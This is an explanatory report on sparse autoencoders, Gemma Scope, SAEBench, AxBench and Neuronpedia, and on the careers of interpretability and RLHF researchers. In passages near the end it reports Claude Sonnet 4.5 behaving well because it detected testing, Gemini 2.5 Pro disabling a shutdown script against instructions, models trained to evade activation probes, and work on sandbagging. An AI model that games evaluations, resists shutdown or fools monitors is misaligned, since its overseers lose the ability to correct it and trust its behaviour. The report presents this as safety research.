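The implications for SAEs in general are less clear. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to capture it. Or the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Smith and colleagues admitted that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should outperform the linear probe. The probe already scored 0.999, so an SAE could hardly have done better than match it. But companies care about this task, and the probe solved it with less compute.

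SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. While looking for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the team found one that responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, and only Alpaca, a source of harmless prompts, contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. The team also found other formatting differences and removed them before the main experiment.

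The comparison was therefore somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe then trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and Engels had found similar flaws by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe, so SAEs may be a convenient way to check a dataset, but not the only one.

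### Measuring the quality of SAEs

A single negative result on one task would have been weak evidence about a whole method, but researchers had by then begun testing released SAEs more systematically. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight measures of quality and applied them to over 200 SAEs of seven designs, as well as to SAEs from Gemma Scope.

One of the measures tests whether an SAE represents related facts with separate latents. The researcher takes the latents that are active on "Paris", replaces some of their values with those for "Tokyo", and asks the model about Paris. With a good SAE, the researcher should be able to change the model's answer for the country to Japan without changing its answer for the language.

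Another measure tests for feature absorption, a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. If an SAE has one latent for words starting with S and another for a particular word such as "snake", it can activate fewer latents by leaving the first off whenever the second is on. The first latent then seems to mean "starts with S" but misses some of those words, which would mislead anyone who used it as a detector.

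Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better scores on the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction error, did not reliably do better on the benchmark's other measures. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on the usual measures but separated concepts much better. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

SAEBench became the standard test, but not all of its scores are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran its measures five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Some scores barely changed, but one varied by 23% of its average at one common setting. That measure removes the latents for one category and checks whether detectors for other categories still work.

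Chanin then scored new SAEs repeatedly during training. At some settings, scores on that measure and a related one got worse with training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either measure. When the SAEs were similar, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those were versions of reconstruction error.

The most reliable of the other measures came from Kantamneni and Engels, whose probing experiments had produced unfavorable results for SAEs. Their measure uses 113 datasets, compared with five in SAEBench's original probing test.

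Matryoshka SAEs did well on both of the measures that Chanin rejects, so the evidence for that design is weaker than it looked in 2025. The evidence probably still holds, because Matryoshka SAEs also led on feature absorption and on the test with Paris and Tokyo, and they beat the other standard designs on the artificial activations in SynthSAEBench.

### Steering with the suites

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope to test steering. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, and tried to make Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers. A language model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency.

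The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. An answer with a 0 on any of the three gets 0, so a model that talks only about the concept and ignores the question fails.

The same benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in text, using AUROC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
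|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best. Among the methods that change activations, the difference between two averages worked better than the SAE latents and needed only a small set of examples. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce it.

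The detection scores also depend heavily on the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used examples to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, still only about the same as the 0.914 scored by a program that counted words. They accepted that poor labels, many of which describe single words instead of broader ideas, explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results.

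In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for Gemma Scope latents whose activity matched a tag. They dropped tags with few posts and latents with little effect on the model's output, then steered the model with the 50 best matches.

On several of the sites, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher. Because the SAEs already existed, Jørgensen and Hansen could run the experiment for most sites within a day on a single machine.

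The researchers claim in their paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the comparison is uneven. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, while the latents were tested only on topics for which the researchers had already found a good match. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on AxBench's, which suggests that they were easier. The experiment shows that Gemma Scope contains latents that steer well and that many of them were hard to find from the published labels. Someone looking for a particular concept may still find no latent for it.

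Jørgensen and Hansen value steering for research, where it can confirm what a latent does. They don't recommend it for products, and describe it as "controlled damage" to a model that already follows written instructions.

### Why the largest suite came after the loss of interest

Smith and colleagues gave their results on harmful prompts as one reason for deprioritising SAE research, though they found these disheartening rather than decisive. They were persuaded because other groups had reported similar failures at the same time, in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, while clear successes against good baselines were rare and mostly involved simple concepts. They argued that such successes should have been easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

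Later that year, the same team released SAEs and related networks with over a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change of priorities and adds only that the team hopes the suite will be useful to others.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the team had lost interest in designing better SAEs rather than in using existing ones. Smith and colleagues had said they would keep using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour. McDougall and colleagues say they released the new suite because SAEs are increasingly used to study how models work, and that outside research with the first suite had encouraged them. Among the problems they list for users to work on, they favour tracing circuits and debugging strange behaviour, and they say they are less excited about new SAE designs.

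The team was also in a good position to make another suite. It could reuse the training setup from the first and add the extra training on conversations and the penalty on overactive latents, two improvements that came from the research that had disappointed it. Outsiders starting from nothing would have found it much harder. Even if SAEs are only moderately useful, it makes sense for one company with the necessary computers to train them once for everybody, provided enough people use them.

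### How a suite ages

A suite works only with the models it was made for. Each latent's direction is a list of numbers, one for each entry in the activations at one layer of one model. A different model arranges its activations differently, so the same list means nothing there. This is true even within one model family. Gemma 3 needed new SAEs for every layer, and Google's documentation page *Gemma Scope* keeps the first suite available for people who still work with Gemma 2.

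SAEs trained on one model can sometimes be reused for a closely related one. When AxBench came out, Gemma Scope had no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so Wu and colleagues used the base model's SAEs, as others commonly did. McDougall and colleagues could turn base SAEs into chat SAEs with some extra training because most of the latents carry over.

Nobody can update a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Gemma 2 to fit Gemma 3, though the code and the experience of training the last suite carry over. Preference datasets last longer because their prompts stay useful. SAE designs also become outdated. The 2024 SAEs for Gemma 2 lack Matryoshka training, so anyone studying that model has to accept that limitation or train better ones.

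Old suites still have some uses. Smith and colleagues point out that a researcher checking a dataset for flaws, like the question marks in Alpaca, can use any model that has SAEs, because the flaws are in the data. Old suites also let researchers compare methods on the same SAEs. Chanin's tests and Jørgensen and Hansen's both used Gemma Scope in 2026, after Gemma Scope 2 was out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, covers 44 released SAEs from both Gemma suites, Llama Scope and an OpenAI set for GPT-2, plus six from Qwen-Scope. Teachers have less reason to keep using an old suite. The makers of ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, planned to switch to Gemma Scope 2 when it was released.

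There is no good count of the papers that use each suite. Google DeepMind says the first one supported safety research on studying hallucinations, finding secrets stored in a model, and training safer models. Four 2026 papers mentioned here use one of the Gemma suites. Three are mainly about SAEs themselves, so they are weak evidence of the suites' lasting worth. The fourth, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what happens inside a model when developers train it on example answers. Four papers are too few to show what most users do, but the suites will outlast interest in SAEs only if research like the fourth becomes common.

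## Neuronpedia, the public browser for model features

To find out what the latents in a dictionary suite respond to, somebody has to run the language model and the SAE on a large amount of text and record where each latent is active. Neuronpedia, a free website, does this for the SAEs it hosts and gives each latent its own page. It started in 2023 as a game about neurons, became a research service for SAEs, and for much of 2026 added tools that don't use SAEs.

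### One latent's page

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a latent's page shows the texts that activated it most, so that a reader can look for what those texts have in common. The page for latent 26625 of one SAE draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens. The latent was active on 0.041% of those tokens, or roughly 1,300.

The page also lists the words that the latent makes more or less likely to come next. The usual method multiplies the latent's direction by the weights that turn the model's last activation into a score for every token. This ignores what the later layers do, so the list is most reliable for latents near the end of the model. For latent 26625, the promoted words include "typical", "example", "sample" and the Turkish word for "example".

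A language model then writes a short explanation. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, described this latent as "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". That may fit the texts it was given, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the latent promotes words for "example". The explanation isn't necessarily wrong, because a latent can respond to one thing and promote another. But the promoted words are so consistent, in more than one language, that they may be the better clue.

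GPT-4o mini was following an OpenAI method that shows the labelling model some texts and how active the latent is on each token. In June 2025 Neuronpedia introduced a method that also shows the model the words the latent promotes.

Some explanations have a score of up to 100, based on how well a language model can predict the latent's activity from the explanation, as in Cunningham and colleagues' check. Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, says on the Manifund funding page *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that the scorer uses the texts with the latent's strongest known activity.

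A steering control lets the user choose how strongly to apply the latent's direction, or steer with a direction from somewhere else.

All of this runs on Neuronpedia's computers, which saves users the most work with large models. The page for one latent in Gemma 3 27B draws on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens in total, taken from OpenAssistant and a collection of chatbot conversations. Someone with only a laptop couldn't run a model of that size on so much text, but they can search the site's 50 million latents and other directions by the meaning of their explanations, or enter a sentence and see which latents it activates. They can also fetch the data with a program or download it in bulk.

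### How labels mislead

A latent might respond to the word "cat" only when a colour comes before it. The texts that activate it most strongly would contain phrases like "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The explanation "the word 'cat'" would predict its activity on these texts almost perfectly and so score highly, but it would wrongly predict activity wherever "cat" appears without a colour. A high score on the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that an explanation fits the rest of a latent's activity.

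Users can catch this mistake by typing "the cat sat down" into the page's test box and checking whether the latent activates. The test takes seconds and is worth doing before relying on any label.

A single explanation also works badly for something with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026), a paper that shares its name with the program that uses TransformerLens, makes this point about neurons. Its method sorts a neuron's activity into groups with different meanings, then checks each explanation against the neuron's actual activity and revises it.

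Some labels on Neuronpedia are malformed. One recent label was the labelling model's rough notes, including a list of tokens and a reminder to look for what they had in common.

Labels are unreliable partly because there are too many latents for people to check. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The group's paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, also introduces five cheaper ways to score explanations. One of them measures the effect of changing the latent, which the activating texts can't show.

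### From a game to a research service

Lin, a former Apple engineer, first built Neuronpedia to explain the neurons of GPT-2 Small. OpenAI had already published explanations written by GPT-4, but Lin thought they weren't very good and asked the public to write better ones. The site became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This doesn't prove that the players' explanations were more accurate, because they were competing for the score, and an explanation can score well while fitting only the texts that activate the neuron most strongly.

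Lin had hoped to use the explanations to train models that could explain neurons, but later decided this was too narrow a use for the site. In early 2024, Lin closed the game and turned to helping researchers, on the advice of Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia added about 295,000 pages for those SAEs. Lin and Bloom's organisation, Decode Research, later began work on Gemma Scope. Decode Research planned to make 40 million pages for that suite and have a model explain each latent, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*.

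Lin released Neuronpedia's code and data in March 2025. The data took up more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million latents and other concepts, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Researchers can now run their own copy of the site and keep it private if they have SAEs they aren't ready to publish. Lin had stopped most other major work for two months to prepare the release, but still considered poor documentation the biggest risk to its usefulness.

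### Tools that don't need SAEs

In May 2026 Neuronpedia added Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The first two autoencoders on the site were for one layer of Gemma 3 27B and one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the descriptions can be wrong. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour from a program, with up to 16 tokens per request.

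Lin and Chanin also gave the first model the directions of SAE latents instead of activations. It sometimes produced reasonable labels, though they say they have no idea why. They then tried to score existing labels by having the second model turn each label back into a direction and comparing the result with the latent's direction. The scores were almost always very bad, and Lin and Chanin suspect their approach was flawed.

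The Jacobian Lens, another Anthropic method, estimates how an activation at one layer will affect the model's final layer and translates that effect into a ranked list of words. In an example from Neuronpedia, a Qwen model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens ranks "spiders" first, although the model never writes the word. By July, Neuronpedia had lenses for 36 models. Each lens took 1,000 prompts to fit, according to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a separate tool that uses them.

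ICA Lens uses independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, to find directions in which the activations are least like a bell curve, for instance because they are usually near zero but occasionally very large. Liu and Han (2026) report in *ICA Lens* that these directions are competitive with public SAEs on SAEBench's probing test, despite being far fewer. The ICA directions also did well on a test of removing one category's directions without disturbing the others, but this is one of the measures Chanin found unreliable. Liu and Han recommend using ICA alongside SAEs. On a sentence about a bank, most of the SAE latents they examined responded to a single word or short phrase, while the ICA directions responded more smoothly to related words such as "deposit" and "cash".

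Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced ICA Lens on 9 November, together with 8.6 million ordinary neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Neuronpedia has returned to neurons, its original subject, just as Tigges and colleagues are arguing that they are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. The site still adds SAEs, including some in 2026 for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

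### interp-engine

In January 2026, Neuronpedia ran several of its models with nnsight. By the end of August, Lin had written a replacement, interp-engine, which now runs all the site's models. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing: interp-engine* that researchers should be able to observe and steer the latest models about as fast as other people can run them.

Lin built it on vLLM, the program that many RLHF libraries use to generate answers. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. Lin's version has 34 hook points that are the same in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so researchers don't need special code for each model.

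In Lin's comparison, interp-engine had over 40 times the throughput of Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library, on a large model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a separate demonstration that ran the Jacobian Lens on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times as fast and gave the same outputs. Both figures can be right because throughput usually measures total work across many simultaneous requests, while the demonstration timed a single answer. Both comparisons come from the developer, and neither includes TransformerLens or nnsight.

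Lin also checked the outputs for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability software, and found errors in some of the other programs. The extra speed lets Neuronpedia host larger models, accept longer texts and allow each user more requests.

### Staff and money

In 2023, Neuronpedia received its first outside funding, $2,500 from Austin Chen of Manifund, who estimated that the work already done would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. In early 2024, Lin asked for $250,000 to cover a year. About $90,000 of that was for taxes, and servers and databases would cost $3,000 to $5,000 a month. Lin was doing all the programming, design, support and fundraising, and working more than 70 hours a week.

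Later in 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom requested funding for another project in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, reporting that Bloom's projects had received over $500,000 through Decode Research and Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's site now lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Anthropic also developed the Jacobian Lens and natural language autoencoders, so Neuronpedia depends on it for new tools as well as money.

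Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges were Decode Research's three named staff when it was making the Gemma Scope pages. Bloom now works at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tigges has also left. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, explains a decision to fund Chanin's work at Decode Research: he thought the organisation needed someone with a research background to work alongside Lin. Neuronpedia doesn't give a current number of staff, but only Lin and Chanin signed its May and June 2026 posts, so the core team is probably about two people, with help from outside contributors.

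### Who uses it, and what would survive

Neuronpedia doesn't publish visitor or request figures, or a count of the papers that rely on it. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the Jacobian lenses either. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's infrastructure, but Manifund wrote that post to raise money and was one of the site's first funders.

A few examples are better evidence that outsiders use Neuronpedia for real work, though they don't show how many do. Wu and colleagues took the concepts for AxBench from Neuronpedia's labels, circuit-tracer users make their graphs on the site, and the developer of Jacobian Lens Playground relies on the site's lenses.

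Neuronpedia's data is less likely to keep its value than the service. The pages for GPT-2 Small are still online and useful to students, but each set of pages describes one model and becomes less useful as researchers move on to newer ones. The newer tools have the same problem, because a Jacobian lens must be fitted, or a natural language autoencoder trained, for each model. Explanations also become easier to replace as the models that write them improve.

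Lin has since closed the game, changed how the site labels latents and replaced the software that runs its models. The main lasting products of the SAE boom here are a service that researchers already know and a team that can quickly put other people's new methods online. The service has also proved useful for work that involves no SAEs, which few SAE products have been tested on.

Neuronpedia is also easier to lose than a dataset. If it closed, people could still use the copies they had downloaded, but steering, search and live tests would stop working until someone else paid for the GPUs. Another group could take over, since the code and data have a permissive MIT licence, but it would need an engineer able to do Lin's job.

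## Researchers trained on the methods

When Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges left Decode Research, their software stayed there, but they kept what they had learned by writing it. Many other people learned to do research by working on RLHF or SAEs, and some have since moved to other problems. How useful their training still is depends on which skills they learned.

### What people learn from a method

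| What people learn | Example from RLHF | Example from SAEs | If the method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Setting the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point | Reviving latents that have stopped activating | Mostly useless |
| Engineering | Keeping several large networks running across many GPUs | Saving and changing the activations of large models | Still useful for other work on language models |
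| Research judgment | Noticing when a rising reward no longer means better answers | Testing a latent's label instead of trusting it | Still useful wherever results are easy to misread |
| Contacts | Colleagues on a company's training team | Mentors and co-authors | Useful if those people also move to other problems |

RLHF succeeded, so its specialists can still use the technique. SAE specialists may not be able to keep using SAEs, but much of what they know isn't specific to them. For example, TransformerLens users were patching activations before the SAE boom and can still do so now that interest in SAEs has declined.

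Working on a disappointing method may improve researchers' judgment, though slowly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent months lowering SAEs' reconstruction error before trying them on practical tasks. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team learned far more from the tasks and now recommends choosing a practical task early and trying the simplest methods first. Researchers who made the mistake of waiting are probably less likely to repeat it.

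### What happened to MATS fellows

Most of the evidence about careers comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, as well as housing, meals and a research manager. In a post meant to attract applicants, MATS says it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security.

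In a 2024 survey, MATS received answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Alumni whose careers were going well were probably more likely to answer the survey. If none of those who didn't reply worked in alignment, the true share would be 36% (78% of the 46% who replied). If all of them did, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't narrow the range. The 49% is also a better estimate than the 78% of the share whose work others relied on, because independent research can be anything from a well-funded project to something to do between jobs.

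These alumni had all finished by summer 2023, just before the first SAE papers. We can therefore learn from their answers how people fared after learning alignment research in general, but almost nothing about the SAE boom.

A smaller follow-up by MATS covers the relevant period. Between April and July 2024, 36 fellows continued their projects in a four-month extension, and about five months later MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three were unemployed. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join such a company, in a technical job outside safety.

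About three-quarters of the fellows had published something, and more than half had a peer-reviewed paper. Those working on interpretability often said that TransformerLens and its tutorials had helped them learn, so this lasting tool was also helping to train researchers. But there were more people who could do this research than jobs for them.

In 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey, most of them from more recent groups. It was voluntary, and engaged or successful alumni were more likely to take part. A page that analyses the answers as part of a review of MATS's admissions contradicts itself about what the fellowship gave people. Its summary ranks connections and credentials above skills, but its table has the opposite order:

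| What alumni said MATS gave them | Number of mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

The counts are more trustworthy than the summary, but skill leads by only two mentions. The page is even less reliable on jobs. In its summary, between 50% and 80% or more of respondents work at safety organisations, but in its table the share is at least 83% for every group. The table also lists all four respondents from the 2024 extension under both safety organisations and leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap or someone miscoded the answers. MATS's own reports are a better guide.

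None of these figures separates people who worked on SAEs from people who worked on other topics. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant. In the Winter 2025 programme, which had about 80 fellows, it reduced interpretability's share and took on more work on evaluations, oversight and control. Good results from recent groups may therefore owe little to interpretability.

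Some projects from that programme used skills from both booms. *RL-Obfuscation* used reinforcement learning to teach language models to evade probes that look for unwanted behaviour in their activations. Probes that scored each token separately were easy to fool, while those that used the whole text were harder to fool. This work requires knowing how to train a model on a reward and how to read its activations, but it doesn't require an SAE.

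### What ARENA teaches

ARENA trains people at an earlier stage. Its five-week course in London teaches the programming and machine learning that safety research requires. For the eighth edition, held in May and June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications, started with 27 participants and finished with 26. Twelve of them had or were working towards a doctorate, in subjects including epidemiology and particle physics, and eight had already done some work or research in AI safety.

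The syllabus still includes the main methods from both booms, with newer ones added.

| Part of the course | Established material | Added for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | TransformerLens, circuits, superposition, SAEs | Linear probes, activation oracles, attribution graphs |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, RLHF | Verifiable rewards |
| Evaluations | Designing tests for models and agents | AI control |
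| Alignment science | None | A new chapter |

Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Attribution graphs are the kind of graph that circuit-tracer makes. AI control is the study of how to prevent harm from a model even if it is trying to bypass its safeguards.

Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Confidence in implementing RLHF with a ready-made version of PPO rose from 4.6 to 8.5.

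These ratings are of participants' confidence, and nobody tested their skills. People also tend to judge their skills differently once they have seen how much there is to know. ARENA tried to allow for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought those ratings were about right, but a sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the gains look larger than they were.

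Participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone. By that estimate, the course saved each of them about a month, assuming they would have finished. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all.

Interpretability was the most popular subject, with nine of the 26 choosing it as a favourite. It was also difficult, and several people said they or others had got through only about half of the week's material. One participant asked whether ARENA should spend less time on it now that the industry's priorities were changing.

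By the end of the ARENA course, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, so the jobs can't be credited to the course. Six more participants were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications came about because the participants were at ARENA or in the shared office that hosts it. Those two applications are the best evidence that the course changes careers, but neither had yet led to a job offer.

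### Whether they would have entered the field anyway

Neither ARENA nor MATS has a comparison group, so the surveys can't show how many participants entered alignment because of the programme. ARENA accepts about one applicant in twenty and selects people who already program well and want to work on safety, many of whom would have entered the field without it. If 78 of every 100 MATS fellows end up in alignment and 60 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 18 researchers and may have improved the others. If only 20 would have, it added 58.

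When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship, though those two words cover a wide range of likelihoods. One respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought that something like its research programme would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

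A few people were unsure that the MATS fellowship had been good for them. One had gone into technical research because of it but was less than 70% confident that this was an improvement. Another had left a job as a machine learning engineer and suspected that staying would have been better engineering training, because the problems at that job were harder.

MATS could produce better evidence than this from its admissions records. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Those who passed a first screening and wanted to do experimental research received a numerical score in the second stage, and roughly the top 600 went on to apply to individual mentors. People just above that cutoff should be very similar to people just below it, so MATS could compare their careers a few years later to measure the effect of having a chance at a place. It would have to follow many people, because it made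 only about 120 offers and most people above the cutoff didn't receive one.

### The claim that interpretability skills transfer

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, disappointed by SAEs and by slow progress towards reverse-engineering whole models, announced in December 2025 that it had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks problems that matter for safety, measures progress on a concrete task, and uses whatever method works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the field's "skills, tools and tastes" transfer well to such problems.

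They base the claim on the experience of interpretability researchers, who know how to work with activations, investigate one odd behaviour in depth, design experiments that could prove them wrong, and look for explanations nobody had thought of.

The main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Lindsey's team found a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases.

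In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a very simple method. The team found a direction by taking the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. SAEs did no better than this method.

An ARENA student could subtract two activations by the end of the first week, but deciding whether the result meant anything was difficult. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't bring back the bad behaviour, so the researchers had to work out what each one was changing. That took judgment they had probably developed through years of working with activations, though not necessarily with SAEs.

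In another of the team's examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, rather than its activations, and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Google DeepMind calls this kind of work the science of misalignment.

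The work is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the claim because careful researchers from many other fields could have done it. The team admits that a scientific mindset is not unique to interpretability. It also has an obvious incentive to believe that its members' skills are still valuable.

Evidence from other sciences is less encouraging. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists who switched topics often in their first 12 years published less and had fewer citations per paper. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who were changing discipline were less likely to get in. Those admitted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. These are correlations, and people may switch because things are already going badly. Moving from SAEs to linear probes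 is a far smaller change than changing discipline, since the models and most of the software stay the same.

Some researchers object to the new direction itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises judging interpretability by a chosen measure of success, and points to the older hope that real understanding of models would pay off in ways nobody could predict. If that hope is justified, the field loses something when its trained researchers turn to quick applications. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, which is still a small number.

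### Where SAE researchers went

Individual careers offer a more direct test, and Joseph Bloom's is the clearest example. Bloom studied computational biology, ran ARENA's career programme and helped maintain TransformerLens while working as an independent researcher. SAELens and Decode Research came after a MATS fellowship with Nanda in early 2024. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, Bloom is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the team recently published work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

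Bloom says the team is concerned with monitoring and auditing models, and with preventing or detecting scheming. SAEs can help with some of this, but the job would exist without them. A government body now relies on someone who became known largely through SAE software, which is what we would expect if Google DeepMind's claim is right.

Callum McDougall's career provides less evidence about whether skills transfer. McDougall founded ARENA, spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and then joined Google DeepMind, where the main result so far has been Gemma Scope 2, the largest SAE project. All of this work is in interpretability. McDougall has also done broader work, including a companion to the *Pragmatic Vision* post and eight new sets of ARENA exercises on alignment science and interpretability, published in February 2026.

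A better example from the same company is its work on linear probes for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Arthur Conmy, who had done early work on finding circuits automatically, was one of the engineers who first added probes to Gemini products, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) came out of this work, and Conmy lists János Kramár and Joshua Engels as its first two authors. Kramár had worked on both Gemma Scope suites. Engels had been a MATS fellow in Winter 2025 and had compared SAE probes with ordinary ones with Kantamneni. The acknowledgements thank Tom Lieberum, the first author of the original Gemma Scope, for engineering tools.

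Several people who had built or tested SAEs then put a competing method, probes, into a commercial product. They already knew how to collect activations at scale and what could go wrong when training a classifier on them. Running experiments in which probes outperformed SAEs had also made them experts in probes.

Others have moved within research. Adam Karvonen led SAEBench and is now the first author of *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models explain their own behaviour accurately by changing something in the prompt and seeing how the model responds. He did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with feedback from Kantamneni. Stefan Heimersheim, who has a doctorate in astronomy, worked on interpretability and on detecting deception at Apollo Research, then joined the research organisation FAR.AI. He now lists Google DeepMind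 as his employer (*Stefan Heimersheim*).

These people are easy to trace because they did well, so their examples show that researchers can transfer their skills, but not that most do. Three of the 18 MATS fellows in the 2024 follow-up were unemployed, and unemployed researchers seldom have a page describing their careers.

### Where the early RLHF team went

No fellowship has surveyed the people who learned RLHF, most of whom probably did so inside companies. The best account of the first team is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, and he writes that Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models and that it had to build much of the software for working with them. Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. Ryan Lowe led the effort to turn the results into a product, which became InstructGPT.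 Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike became the team's leader.

Irving later became chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because coordination is important and gets too few resources. The institute's chief scientist and its head of model transparency therefore came from opposite booms.

Leike and John Schulman, another author of the InstructGPT paper, both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Schulman said the aim was to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024). By January 2025 Jeff Wu, the paper's second author, had also moved to Anthropic and switched to interpretability, co-writing the long review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Bloom, Nanda and others (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

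MATS's *Thomas McGrath* lists interpretability and RLHF data quality among McGrath's work at DeepMind, before he co-founded the interpretability company Goodfire.

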